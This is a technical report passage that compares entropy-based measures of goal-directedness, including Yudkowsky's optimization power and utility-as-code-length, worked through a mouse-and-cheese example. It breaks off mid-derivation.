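# Entropy-Based Measures of Goal-Directedness and Optimization Power

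## What is measured, and what would make the measures a family

Entropy-based measures of goal-directedness quantify how strongly a system steers the world toward some outcomes over others. The system can be an animal, a thermostat, a chess program or a trained language model. The measures usually use bits, information theory's unit of uncertainty; a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. This raises the questions of whether bits can express an amount of steering at all, and whether the existing measures form a family, as the various entropies of information theory do, or only share a unit.

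This report compares seven proposals. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) measures how small a share of the possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved. A second proposal treats utility as a code length. A third, the least-change measure, finds the smallest change from default behaviour that would do as well as the agent did. A fourth counts the entropy that a controller removes from its environment. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) scores how well behaviour can be predicted by assuming a goal. Of the remaining two, one weights policies and goals by their simplicity, and the other measures the divergence of a trained language model from its base model.

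Goal-directedness can also be measured without bits. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a normalised score, where 0 is random performance and 1 is full use of the agent's capabilities. An agent that is poor at measuring blocks will not build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it does its best with the measurements it has. The score is easy to read, but it depends on a separate estimate of what the agent can do, and the sum of scores on two unrelated tasks is meaningless. Much of the appeal of bits is that they can be added.

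### The mouse, its default and its utility

All the calculations use one small example from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced MEG. A mouse starts in the middle of a grid. Cheese lies to the left or to the right with equal chance. The mouse observes which, then goes to the correct side 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has utility +1 and missing it has utility −1.

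To call 80% an achievement, we need something to compare it with. The default distribution, or baseline, gives the probabilities we assume outcomes (or actions) would have without optimization. The mouse's default chance of getting the cheese is 1/2, the chance it would have if it chose by tossing a coin.

Even in a case this simple, somebody had to choose the default, because the mouse's behaviour doesn't determine which comparison is right. If the default is a grid with no mouse, the chance that the mouse gets the cheese is zero, and any success looks infinitely improbable. If the default is a mouse with no particular goal, and such mice drift toward the smell of food and end up at the cheese 60% of the time, then an 80% success rate is a much smaller achievement.

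A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that expected values reproduce an agent's choices among gambles. Adding a constant to all the numbers, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, doesn't change these choices, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. If cheese counts +1 and no cheese counts −1, the mouse's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, against a default of 0. If cheese counts 1 and no cheese counts 0, the mouse's expected utility is 0.8, against a default of 0.5. The gain from steering falls from 0.6 to 0.3, even though the mouse behaves the same way. Ratios of differences stay the same, so on both scales the mouse covers 60% of the distance from the default to certain success. MacDermott and colleagues therefore require that a measure give the same value on every such scale.

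The example has only two outcomes, so all utility functions that prefer cheese are the same up to shift and scale, and the utilities therefore carry no more information than the ranking does. An example needs at least three outcomes to distinguish a measure that uses *how much* better one outcome is than another from a measure that uses only their order.

### Four quantities from information theory

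Entropy, in Claude Shannon's sense, is the average surprise of a random event, where the surprise of something with probability $p$ is $\log_2(1/p)$. For a distribution $p$ over several outcomes,

$$H(p) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}.$$

The mouse's successes have probability 0.8 and a surprise of 0.322 bits each; its failures have probability 0.2 and a surprise of 2.322 bits each. The average surprise is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits. With natural logarithms this is 0.500 nats, since one nat is about 1.44 bits. The choice of logarithm changes only the unit, but papers differ in which they use, so their numbers often need converting.

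Cross-entropy is the average code length when events follow one distribution $p$ and the code was built for another distribution $r$:

$$H(p, r) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{r_i}.$$

A code built for a fair coin uses one bit for every event. If we record the mouse's hits and misses with it, the cross-entropy is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1 bit.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the difference between the two, the extra length paid for using the wrong code:

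$$D(p \,\|\, r) = H(p, r) - H(p) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{r_i}.$$

For the mouse against its default, this gives 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. This is also the average evidence an observer gains per trial for the 80% hypothesis over a coin toss. Over 36 trials, that adds up to about 10 bits, or odds of roughly a thousand to one.

The order of the arguments matters. Swapping them, so that events follow the fair coin and the code is designed for the mouse, gives a divergence of 0.322 bits. The difference between the two directions can be far larger. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, takes a language with two equally common symbols and a code designed for a language where the first symbol has probability $2^{-1000}$. The code uses 1,000 bits for a symbol that occurs half the time, so the divergence is at least 499 bits. In the opposite direction it is less than 1 bit. If $r$ gives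 probability zero to something that does happen under $p$, the divergence is infinite, which is why removing the mouse from the grid was such a bad default.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X; Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy of $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known, averaged over the values of $Y$. Take the mouse's move as $X$ and the position of the cheese as $Y$. The mouse goes left half the time overall, so its move has one bit of entropy. Once we know where the cheese is, the move has probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, with entropy 0.722. The mutual information is 0.278 bits.

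The mutual information equals the KL divergence from the default here because the example is symmetric. If we take 60% as the default chance of cheese, the divergence drops to 0.132 bits, while the mutual information stays at 0.278 bits because it doesn't depend on a default. A match between two measures in the mouse example is therefore a reason to look for a theorem relating them, but not evidence enough to conclude that they match in general.

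### What receives the score

Proposals also differ in what they score. The narrowest choice is a single outcome, such as the mouse getting the cheese. A mouse that decides by coin toss would get the cheese half the time, so we can hardly distinguish it from a mouse that seeks the cheese by looking at one success. We have to average an outcome score over many trials before it describes the mouse.

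A distribution over outcomes, here (0.8, 0.2), describes how often each outcome occurs in the long run but not how the mouse brings it about. A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time, as the coin-tosser does, though its behaviour is perfectly regular. A system's policy is the probabilities with which it takes each action, given what it observes. Both mice follow a blind policy, one whose actions are independent of the state of the environment. A score for policies can tell the two mice apart, but a score for outcome distributions must rate them equally.

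In information theory, a channel is a table of probabilities for each output given each input, so a policy is also a channel from observation to action. We usually score a policy by comparing it with what would best serve a goal, but we can score it as a channel without a utility function, by measuring only how much the action depends on the observation. A mouse that runs to the *wrong* side 80% of the time has the same 0.278 bits of mutual information as our mouse, even though it usually misses the food.

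### The Rényi entropies, a family that earns the name

Information theory already has a set of measures that share much more than a unit. In 1961 the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi, in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, studied a single formula with a parameter α, the order:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log_2 \sum_i p_i^{\alpha}.$$

At order 1 the formula divides by zero, but its limit there is Shannon entropy. Two other members have names of their own. Rubboli, Haapasalo and Tomamichel (2026), in *A complete characterisation of conditional entropies*, list the Hartley entropy as the limit at order 0 and the min-entropy, which cryptographers rely on, as the limit at infinity. For the mouse's distribution the values are:

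| Order | Name | What it computes | Value for (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hartley entropy | log of the number of possible outcomes | 1 bit |
| 1 | Shannon entropy | average surprise | 0.722 bits |
| ∞ | min-entropy | surprise of the likeliest outcome | 0.322 bits |

For any distribution, the values fall as the order rises, unless all outcomes are equally likely. Each value is minus the logarithm of an average of the probabilities, with each probability weighted by itself. The average is the harmonic mean at order 0, the geometric mean at order 1, and the maximum at infinity. These averages increase from first to last, so minus their logarithms decrease. When all outcomes are equally likely, the averages are equal and every member gives the same value, which is one bit for a fair coin.

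The Rényi divergences form a matching family, with KL divergence at order 1. When the default is uniform, each divergence is the largest possible entropy minus the entropy of the same order, so the mouse scores 0, 0.278 and 0.678 bits at orders 0, 1 and infinity. Gour and Tomamichel (2020), in *Entropy and relative entropy from information-theoretic principles*, proved that entropies and divergences correspond one to one under mild conditions. Besides a choice of scale, they required two properties of a divergence: processing the data never makes two distributions easier to tell apart, and divergences add over independent repetitions. Every divergence with both properties lies between the Rényi divergences of order 0 and infinity. For the mouse, these bounds are far apart, at 0 and 0.678 bits, and a theorem of this kind does not determine which value between them to use.

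Four axioms, which Rényi quotes from the mathematician Faddeev, single out Shannon entropy from the rest of the family. Under the first three, entropy does not depend on the order in which we list the outcomes, it varies continuously with the probability when there are two outcomes, and it equals one bit for a fair coin. The fourth, the grouping rule, is the most restrictive. If we split an outcome of probability $p_1$ into two, the entropy must rise by $p_1$ times the entropy of the split.

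Suppose we also record which paw the mouse uses when it takes the cheese, and it uses left and right equally often. The distribution goes from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and by the grouping rule, entropy should rise by 0.8 bits. Shannon entropy does, from 0.722 to 1.522 bits, but Hartley entropy rises by only 0.585 bits and min-entropy by a full bit. Leinster proves a slightly stronger version of Faddeev's theorem, in which continuity and a general form of the grouping rule are enough to determine Shannon entropy up to a constant factor. *An axiomatic characterization of mutual information* (2021) uses Faddeev's theorem to characterise mutual information.

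Gour and Tomamichel see no evident reason why every meaningful additive measure of uncertainty should obey the grouping rule. They assume only that entropy never falls when we randomly shuffle the labels of the outcomes, and that the entropies of independent events add. They end by asking whether every measure that meets these conditions is a mixture of Rényi entropies. The answer is yes, which Rubboli and colleagues credit to Mu and colleagues and prove in outline. The weaker axioms therefore allow the whole Rényi family and its weighted averages, which the grouping rule narrows to one member of the family.

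The proof uses a theorem about large samples. If every Rényi entropy of one distribution is strictly below that of another, then enough independent copies of the lower one can be turned into as many copies of the higher one by random shuffling alone. Together, the Rényi entropies determine which conversions are possible given enough copies, and this connects them more strongly than a common formula does.

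A common formula alone is easy to find. The Tsallis entropies also have one parameter and Shannon entropy as a limit, but they are not additive over independent variables. At order 2, the Tsallis entropy is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which gives 0.5 for one fair coin and 0.75, rather than 1, for two independent fair coins.

The shared logarithm is also only weak evidence that the measures are related. *All you need is log* (Balsubramani, 2026) explains why it keeps appearing. If a measure adds across independent repetitions, repeating an experiment $n$ times multiplies the measure by $n$ and raises the underlying probabilities to the $n$th power. Among well-behaved functions, only a logarithm turns those powers into multiples, so any additive score built from probabilities will be in bits, whatever it measures.

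Another point in favour of Shannon entropy, independent of Faddeev's axioms, is that it sets the limit on how compactly we can store data. Suppose we want to store a record of the mouse's hits and misses. Coding each trial separately takes at least one bit per trial. But we can code trials in pairs, writing 0 for two hits, 10 for a hit then a miss, 110 for a miss then a hit, and 111 for two misses. This averages 1.56 bits per pair, or 0.78 per trial. The best code for blocks of three averages 0.728 bits per trial. No uniquely decodable code of this kind can average less than the entropy, here 0.722 bits per trial, but we can get as close to it as we like by using long enough blocks. This result is Shannon's source coding theorem, which Leinster sets out.

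### Five tests

The Rényi case suggests what to ask of the seven measures of steering.

1. Is there a common formula? One expression with a parameter would do, and so would exact identities, like the one that makes KL divergence the difference of cross-entropy and entropy. The measures would have to take the same kind of input for this to work, or someone would have to supply a rule for passing from, say, policies to outcomes.

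2. Do inequalities hold between members? If one measure never exceeds another, a low value of the larger one rules out a high value of the smaller. A ranking that reverses from one environment to the next gives no such guarantee.

3. Are there limit theorems? Measures that disagree about a single trial might converge, per trial, over many independent ones, or one might turn into another as some parameter goes to an extreme.

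4. Do axioms single out a member? Somebody would have to write down what an amount of steering ought to satisfy, such as indifference to the scale of utility and additivity over unrelated tasks, and then prove that one formula alone fits. The grouping rule is a warning that the decisive axiom may also be the one hardest to defend.

5. Does the number have a practical meaning? For entropy the answer is storage. For steering it might be the observations a system needs in order to do as well as it does, or the trials an observer needs to tell it from the default. Either would give somebody a reason to care whether the mouse scores 0.278 or 0.678.

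## Yudkowsky's optimization power: the share of outcomes at least as good

In October 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of advanced AI, proposed a number for how small a target an intelligence manages to hit. The method in *Measuring Optimization Power* needs a preference ordering over outcomes and some measure of how many outcomes there are, which in simple cases just means counting them. It has four steps:

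1. Rank the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, including that one.
3. Divide by the total number of outcomes.
4. Take minus the logarithm in base 2.

Step 3 gives the size of the target as a share of all possible outcomes. Yudkowsky takes the logarithm because these shares can be extremely small. If you shuffled the letters of a book at random, you would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. A one-in-a-million outcome scores 19.9 bits, and each additional bit means the target is half as large.

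*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a simple example. If a system achieves the second-best of eight outcomes, two outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved, so the share is 2/8 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0.

Counting only makes sense if every outcome would be equally likely without optimization. The same post therefore replaces the count with a default distribution $p$:

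$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = \log_2 \frac{1}{p(\text{outcomes at least as good as } x)}.$$

Now 2 bits means that the default chance of doing at least this well was 1/4. For an action with uncertain results, the post takes the expected value. If action $a$ leads to outcome $x$ with probability $p_a(x)$, then

$$\mathrm{OP}(a) = \sum_x p_a(x)\,\mathrm{OP}(x).$$

For the mouse, getting the cheese scores 1 bit, because the default chance of doing that well is 1/2. Missing it scores 0 bits, because every outcome is at least as good as a miss. The mouse succeeds 80% of the time, so it averages 0.8 bits. A mouse that moves at random averages 0.5 bits, and one that runs the wrong way 80% of the time averages 0.2. If we raise the default chance of cheese to 60%, a success scores 0.74 bits, and the average for the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time falls to 0.59.

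Yudkowsky describes optimization power as a kind of entropy. Eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits of entropy. If we learn only that the outcome is one of the best two, 1 bit remains, and the drop of 2 bits is the optimization power. Total physical entropy needn't drop too. In Yudkowsky's example, a switch in an unknown position determines whether the world survives. Forcing the switch into the right position removes one bit of entropy from it and moves that bit elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Our preferences don't depend on the photon, so relative to them the world is one bit more orderly.

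### Luck alone earns more than zero

A system with no optimization at all still gets a positive average score, like the random mouse's half a bit, because the score is never negative and is positive whenever the outcome is better than the worst one.

We can calculate this average exactly when the ranking is continuous, with no ties. Let $T$ be the default probability of doing at least as well as the system did. If the system simply follows the default, $T$ is below 0.1 when the outcome lands in the top tenth, which happens 10% of the time. The same goes for every other fraction, so $T$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average score is then

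$$\int_0^1 -\ln t \; dt = 1 \text{ nat} \approx 1.44 \text{ bits}.$$

With $n$ equally likely ranked outcomes, the default average is $\log_2 n - \frac{1}{n}\log_2 n!$, which climbs toward the same limit:

| Equally likely ranked outcomes | Default average | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 bits | 1 bit |
| 4 | 0.85 bits | 2 bits |
| 8 | 1.09 bits | 3 bits |
| 64 | 1.38 bits | 6 bits |
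| continuous ranking | 1.44 bits | no limit |

So the average score for acting at random depends on how finely we rank the outcomes. If we start ranking the mouse's successes by how fast it gets the cheese, the random mouse's average goes up, though its behavior hasn't changed. A raw score of 1 bit could be perfect on a task with two outcomes or slightly worse than chance on a task with eight.

The obvious fix is to subtract the default average. Our mouse then scores 0.3 bits, the random mouse 0, and the wrong-way mouse −0.3, which seems about right. Alex Altair, who has tried to develop the 2008 proposal into a general theory of optimization, takes a different approach in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023). Altair is uneasy that the median state already has one bit, since an average state ought to have none. The draft therefore treats the score like voltage, meaningful only as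 a difference between two points. It defines "relative optimization" as the later state's score minus the earlier state's. A system that moves from fourth-best of eight states to second-best gains 1 bit, and one that moves back loses it. If the default distribution stays the same over time, a system that merely follows it gains nothing on average.

### A p-value on a log scale

Statisticians have used this formula for decades. A p-value is the probability, if some hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the default replaces the hypothesis and "good" replaces "extreme", the p-value is the share from step 3. Its negative logarithm is called the S-value or surprisal, and *There are natural scores* (Greenland, 2021) cites uses by Fisher in 1948 and Good in 1956. *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science* (Rafi and Greenland, 2020) explains that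 $s$ heads in a row give $s$ bits of evidence against the claim that a coin isn't biased toward heads. The usual threshold of p = 0.05 is 4.32 bits, a little more surprising than four heads in a row.

The average of 1 nat is also well known in statistics. Greenland and Rafi (2020), in *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values*, call it the expected "noise" contribution and note that it is no higher when the data are discrete. They mention that Good's approach amounts to subtracting the 1 nat, but they don't follow it because negative amounts of evidence are awkward. This is less of a problem when measuring steering, where a negative amount can describe a case like the wrong-way mouse.

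They also correct a mistake in early versions of their work, which said that S-values are additive across independent studies. Suppose our mouse gets the cheese in 8 trials out of 10. Adding up the trials gives 8 bits, but a random mouse would collect 5 bits this way on average. If we instead rank whole records by the number of successes, 56 of the 1,024 equally likely records have eight or more, so the score is 4.19 bits. A random mouse with five successes scores 0.68 bits. Altair's draft shows the same effect with three coin tosses, where three heads score 3 bits but two heads score only 1 bit.

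Adding the bits from separate trials is correct only if "at least as good" means at least as good on every trial. Under that definition, a record with a miss only on Monday and one with a miss only on Tuesday cannot be compared, so there is no single ranking of all records. Any single ranking that respects the separate ones counts at least as many outcomes as at least as good, so it gives at most the sum. This weakens one of the main attractions of using bits, which is that they add across trials.

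An old objection to p-values also applies to this measure. Yudkowsky writes that a high score "plugs directly into Bayesian updating" as evidence for an optimizer. An early commenter on the 2008 post objected that Bayesian evidence depends on the probability of the actual outcome under each hypothesis, not on the tail probability. If we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though an outcome at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

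I think the commenter is right, and the mouse shows the difference in miniature.

A success is 1.6 times as likely under the 80% hypothesis as under a coin toss, so it provides 0.68 bits of evidence for the hypothesis. A miss provides 1.32 bits of evidence against it. At an 80% success rate, the average is 0.278 bits in favor of the hypothesis, which is the KL divergence. Optimization power is 1 bit for a success and 0 bits for a miss, so it averages 0.8 bits.

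A very high score doesn't establish that an optimizer is present. Greenland points out that a small p-value counts against the hypothesis and all the background assumptions together, without identifying which failed. Similarly, 20 bits of optimization power may mean that something is steering, or that we got the default wrong.

We can also get a high score by picking the goal after seeing the outcome. If we toss a coin 30 times and then declare that somebody wanted exactly that sequence, the result scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky's answer is to count the bits needed to describe the goal. Naming a goal is worthwhile only if it shortens the total message needed to describe what happens, including the description of the goal. Describing a random sequence of 30 tosses takes 30 bits, so calling it a goal doesn't shorten the message.

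### Power and effort

The formula has no term for effort, so a process can raise its score just by making more attempts. Drawing a thousand random outcomes and keeping the best (which language model developers call best-of-n sampling) scores about 11 bits on average. A commenter in 2008 complained that the measure ignores the number of trials. Another compared a climber on a single hill with one who finds the highest peak in a whole range. Both may reach equally rare heights, but the second task seems much harder.

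Yudkowsky replied that he was "just trying to integrate over a measure", not to describe how hard the space is for a particular kind of search. A problem that is difficult for one mind can be solved by a short program in another. How impressive a solution looks to humans is a separate, messier quantity because it depends on what they find obvious. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did their work once, but the machine has to search for good moves in every game.

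Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) adds that the bits measure how hard a solution is to find by chance, not how good it is. An AI is nothing to fear if its plan is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human plan but only slightly better. A commenter replied that this comes from the problem. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of 1, the first bit gets you to at least 0.99, and the next hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

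A harder case from the same discussion compares subtraction with satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Nobody knew an efficient general method for satisfiability, but we can set up the two tasks so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either. A pocket calculator that subtracts correctly then gets the same score as a program that solves satisfiability efficiently, even though such a program would transform computer science.

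One critic thought exhaustive search would get the highest score without any intelligence. Armstrong replied that the measure is based on the outcome achieved, so a search that runs out of time scores nothing. This seems correct, but it means that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware, power supply and deadline, rather than to an algorithm.

Yudkowsky's next post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), accounts for effort by dividing optimization power by the resources used, or by the optimization that went into building the system, and calls the result intelligence. A comment under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) limits this measure to intermediate goals, because resources matter only when an agent could use them for something else, and an agent has no other use for them when its ultimate goal is at stake. Dovetail, an agent theory research group,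 now uses "optimization power" only for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics.

This means that we can't predict from the score how a system would do on another task, though the score still describes its results.

### Whose default?

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that the measure mostly reflects the environment. In the commenter's example, you have one button that produces the world you consider best and another that produces a taco. If the best world is one of $2^{100}$ equally likely worlds, pressing the first button scores 100 bits, though both buttons are equally easy to press. Similarly, getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert.

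We can fix the two-button case by changing the default. If the default is to press one of the two buttons at random, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0. The commenter anticipates this and answers that choosing the right default is itself the problem, because once we know how likely each outcome is in Berkeley or the desert, we have already mostly explained what makes a task hard. This is a fair objection, since the formula turns a default into a score but doesn't help us find the default.

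Abram Demski makes a related objection in *Meaning and Agency* (2023). When a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't predict a single turn, but you can predict that you will arrive. To score your friend's driving, you would need a default something like random turns at every junction. Your actual beliefs don't give that distribution, because you believe your friend is competent. You would have to forget the driver while keeping everything else you know about the city, which requires knowing which parts of the world are the driver. Demski suspects that any explicit procedure for this would contain an "agency detector". The measure could then only check agents we had already found.

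Altair doesn't find the deletion so strange, since when we admire a friend's competence, we compare what they did with what a typical person would have done. Altair also suggests comparing the system's path with the average over all the paths it could have taken. This doesn't require removing the optimizer, because the other paths far outweigh its own in the average. Demski agrees that people can make the first comparison in practice, but doubts that it has a satisfying mathematical version without an agency detector. The average over paths needs no detector, but it still needs a weight for each path. Altair accepts this, arguing that optimization only has meaning relative to some expectation.

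A third complaint came from Garrett Baker, another commenter on the 2023 post, who found it odd that learning how a system works should make its results less optimized. If you wrote the algorithm, you know where it will end up, so nothing it does surprises you. Altair replied that the default is what you would expect if no optimizer were present, not what you actually expect, and that you can work out this default even when you know there is an optimizer.

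A reply in the same thread gives a case where knowledge raises the score. You build a robot that tidies rooms, and you think a messy room has only a 1/2048 chance of ending up tidy without it. If the room ends up tidy with the robot there, the robot scores 11 bits. The score would have been lower if you had been less sure that the room would otherwise stay messy. For anyone who would rather not rely on an imagined room, the reply suggests a controlled experiment with the same messy room set up twice, once with the robot and once without.

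The experiment turns the default into a frequency that two observers can agree on, which answers much of Baker's complaint. But someone must still choose the control, and removing the system doesn't always work, as the grid with no mouse showed. Extreme confidence about the default can also change the score a lot. If you had put the chance of the room becoming tidy on its own at one in a million, the robot would have scored about 20 bits for the same result.

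Baker wasn't satisfied, and compared the approach to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair responded that the formula measures optimization but doesn't define it. Optimization happens when a system's state moves up an ordering, and bits measure how much of it there is, just as length measures how much of an object there is without defining what an object is. This answers the charge of circularity, but unlike length, the number of bits depends on a choice of default.

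### Rankings without distances

The score depends only on the order of the outcomes. If three outcomes are equally likely, the second-best scores 0.58 bits whether their utilities are 10, 9 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0, even though it is nearly as good as the best outcome in the first case and nearly as bad as the worst in the second.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to account for utility by measuring the share of default expected utility, relative to the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Shifting or rescaling the utilities doesn't change this share, but the choice of worst outcome does. For the mouse, all the utility above the minimum comes from the cheese, so success scores 0 bits. Adding an outcome with utility −1,000 that never happens raises the score to almost exactly 1 bit. The post drops the idea because of this sensitivity. Garrabrant's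 later least-change measure starts from a list of formal requirements that Yudkowsky's measure doesn't meet.

Yudkowsky also suggested scoring plans instead of outcomes, by how improbable it is that a random plan would have an expected utility at least as high. The mouse has four plans that involve no randomness: always go left, always go right, go toward the cheese, and go away from it. Going toward the cheese is the best of the four and scores 2 bits. If we also allow every mixture of left and right for each position of the cheese, and spread the default probability evenly over them, our 80% mouse scores 3.64 bits and a perfect mouse scores infinity. This version ranks plans by expected utility, but it needs a default distribution over plans, and the score depends heavily on which plans we allow.

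Altair thinks a measure of optimization needs only an ordering of states, not distances between them. Agents use utility functions to choose between gambles, but optimization also happens without agents. We can predict that erosion will wear a mountain down without knowing much about the chemistry of rock, yet the mountain has no beliefs and makes no choices. Natural selection and a ball rolling into a crater also move up an ordering without weighing how much better one state is than another. On this view, an agent is a special kind of optimizing system, and only agents need utilities.

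*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) tests this view on systems with uncertain results. If one agent reaches the best or the third-best state with equal chance, and another splits its chances between the second-best and the fourth-best, we can't always tell from an ordering which does better on average. We could average the bits, as we did for the mouse, but then the bits act as utilities, and the default sets them without regard to what the agent wants. With eight equally likely outcomes, getting the second-best for certain scores 2 bits, and an even gamble between the best and the third-best scores 2.21. The gamble scores higher even if the agent barely distinguishes the best from the second-best and dreads the third-best.

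Altair works with deterministic systems, where this doesn't arise because each system follows one path to one end state, and the ordering is enough to tell whether that state is an improvement. But the mouse misses one time in five, so its 0.8 bits already depend on a utility scale that nobody chose.

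## Utility as code length: Ortega and Braun, and Wentworth

Yudkowsky's measure doesn't account for how much better one outcome is than another. We can include this by using the utilities to build a code that gives better outcomes shorter codewords. Optimizing the world then means making its description shorter, on average, in that code.

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, gives the example of building a house. Building the house shortens the description of a plot of land if the code uses few bits for a plot with a house on it and many bits for one with piles of lumber. This is true from many starting points, for instance if somebody first moves all the lumber ten feet to the left.

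### From utilities to probabilities

The best code for a probability distribution $q$ has length $\log(1/q(x))$ for outcome $x$, so choosing a code amounts to choosing a distribution. We need one in which better outcomes have higher probabilities. Raise $e$ to the power of each outcome's utility, then divide by the total $Z$ so that the results add up to 1:

$$q(x) = \frac{e^{u(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} e^{u(x')}.$$

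For the mouse, cheese has utility +1 and no cheese has utility −1, so the exponentials are 2.718 and 0.368. Dividing each by their sum, 3.086, gives $q$, which assigns 88.1% to cheese and 11.9% to no cheese. We call $q$ the target distribution. It expresses the utilities as probabilities, and is neither a forecast of what the mouse will do nor the default distribution.

The equivalence takes two lines to prove. By the definition of $q$, the code length of an outcome is $\ln(1/q(x)) = \ln Z - u(x)$. If outcomes actually follow a distribution $p$, the average code length is

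$$H(p, q) = \ln Z - \mathbb{E}_p[u].$$

$Z$ depends only on the utility function, so anything that raises expected utility lowers the cross-entropy by the same amount. For the mouse, $\ln Z$ is 1.127. A random mouse has an expected utility of 0 and therefore a cross-entropy of 1.127 nats. Our mouse has an expected utility of 0.6, which lowers the cross-entropy by 0.6 nats to 0.527 nats.

Unlike optimization power, this saving depends on how far apart the outcomes' utilities are. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 10, 9 and 0, getting the second-best saves 2.67 nats compared with the default average. If the utilities are 10, 1 and 0, getting the second-best takes 2.67 nats more than the default average. Optimization power is 0.58 bits in both cases.

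In Wentworth's setup, $p$ comes from an observer's model of the world, and $q$ describes what the world is moving toward. Neither has to exist inside the optimizer, and there may be no identifiable optimizer.

Something with a short description in this code needn't be simple in the ordinary sense. One commenter wanted a wall with as many cubbyholes as possible for storing pigeons, and each added hole makes the wall more complex. Wentworth answered by giving smooth walls even longer codewords than walls full of holes.

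Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, asked what happens if utility has no upper limit. A code has a shortest codeword, so there must be a best outcome, but someone who wants paperclips can always want one more. Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more paperclips also takes more bits to describe before it is optimized, which leaves more bits to save. This answers the objection if the world can hold only finitely many paperclips.

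With no limit on paperclips, $Z$ is infinite and every codeword is infinitely long. Wentworth handles this by starting with a limit of $n$ paperclips, letting $n$ grow, and tracking only the differences between code lengths. Each additional paperclip still saves one nat. We can still compare actions this way, but subtracting the infinite part leaves a "code length" equal to minus the utility, and no actual code has codewords of those lengths.

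### Predictability and closeness to the target

Cross-entropy is entropy plus KL divergence, $H(p) + D(p \,\|\, q)$, so we can shorten the average description by making outcomes more predictable or by bringing their distribution closer to the target. The values for several mice, in nats, are:

| Mouse | Entropy | Divergence from target | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| goes the wrong way 80% of the time | 0.500 | 1.227 | 1.727 |
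| tosses a coin | 0.693 | 0.434 | 1.127 |
| gets the cheese 80% of the time | 0.500 | 0.027 | 0.527 |
| gets the cheese 88.1% of the time | 0.365 | 0 | 0.365 |
| always gets the cheese | 0 | 0.127 | 0.127 |

Our mouse and the one that usually goes the wrong way are equally predictable, so they have the same entropy, but their divergences from the target differ. Once a mouse goes the right way more than 88.1% of the time, further improvement increases its divergence, but its entropy falls faster, so the perfect mouse still has the shortest description.

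"Making the world look like the target" is therefore a slightly misleading summary. One commenter pointed out that if we could impose any distribution, we would put all the probability on the best outcome and would not need to balance the two terms. Wentworth agreed and added that the divergence still determines which outcome to choose.

The summary becomes accurate when the entropy can't change. Wentworth suggests that this is often the case in thermodynamics, and shows how to make it so by recording more variables. Suppose we toss a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and record both results. We then choose which coin decides whether the mouse gets the cheese. The record includes both tosses, so its entropy is 1.193 nats whichever coin we choose. If the target treats all four combinations of tosses as equally likely, switching from the fair coin to the biased one lowers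 the divergence from 1.320 to 0.720 nats. The saving is still 0.6 nats, but it now comes entirely from the divergence. Recording the extra variables therefore changes how the saving is divided between predictability and closeness, but not the total.

The order of the divergence's arguments matters here too. Leon Lang, who reviewed the post, noticed that it reverses them. With $D(q \,\|\, p)$ in place of $D(p \,\|\, q)$, the perfect mouse would be infinitely far from the target, because the mouse never misses and the target distribution gives misses a probability of 11.9%.

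### Why the conversion is a logarithm

Wentworth suspected that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already said all this. In the comments, James Fox and Matt MacDermott explained that Friston's theory of active inference contains the same cross-entropy, plus a term for information gained. In that theory, agents act to reduce the mismatch between what they expect and what they sense. Friston also often uses the same exponential formula to turn preferences into probabilities.

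Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun had reached the formula about a decade before Wentworth, starting from behaviour. If a system does some things more often than others, we might say that it prefers them. Ortega and Braun, in *A conversion between utility and information*, ask what numbers could express such preferences, and set three requirements for the reward $r$ of an event:

1. Rewards are real numbers.
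2. Rewards add: $r(x \text{ and } y) = r(x) + r(y \text{ given } x)$. The reward of coffee and a croissant is the reward of the coffee plus the reward of a croissant once you have the coffee.
3. One event has a higher reward than another exactly when it is more probable.

These requirements force a logarithm. By the third, equally probable events have equal rewards, so the reward is some increasing function $f$ of probability. Take $n$ events in a row, each with probability $p$ given the ones before it. All of them together have probability $p^n$, and their rewards add, so

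$$f(p^n) = n f(p).$$

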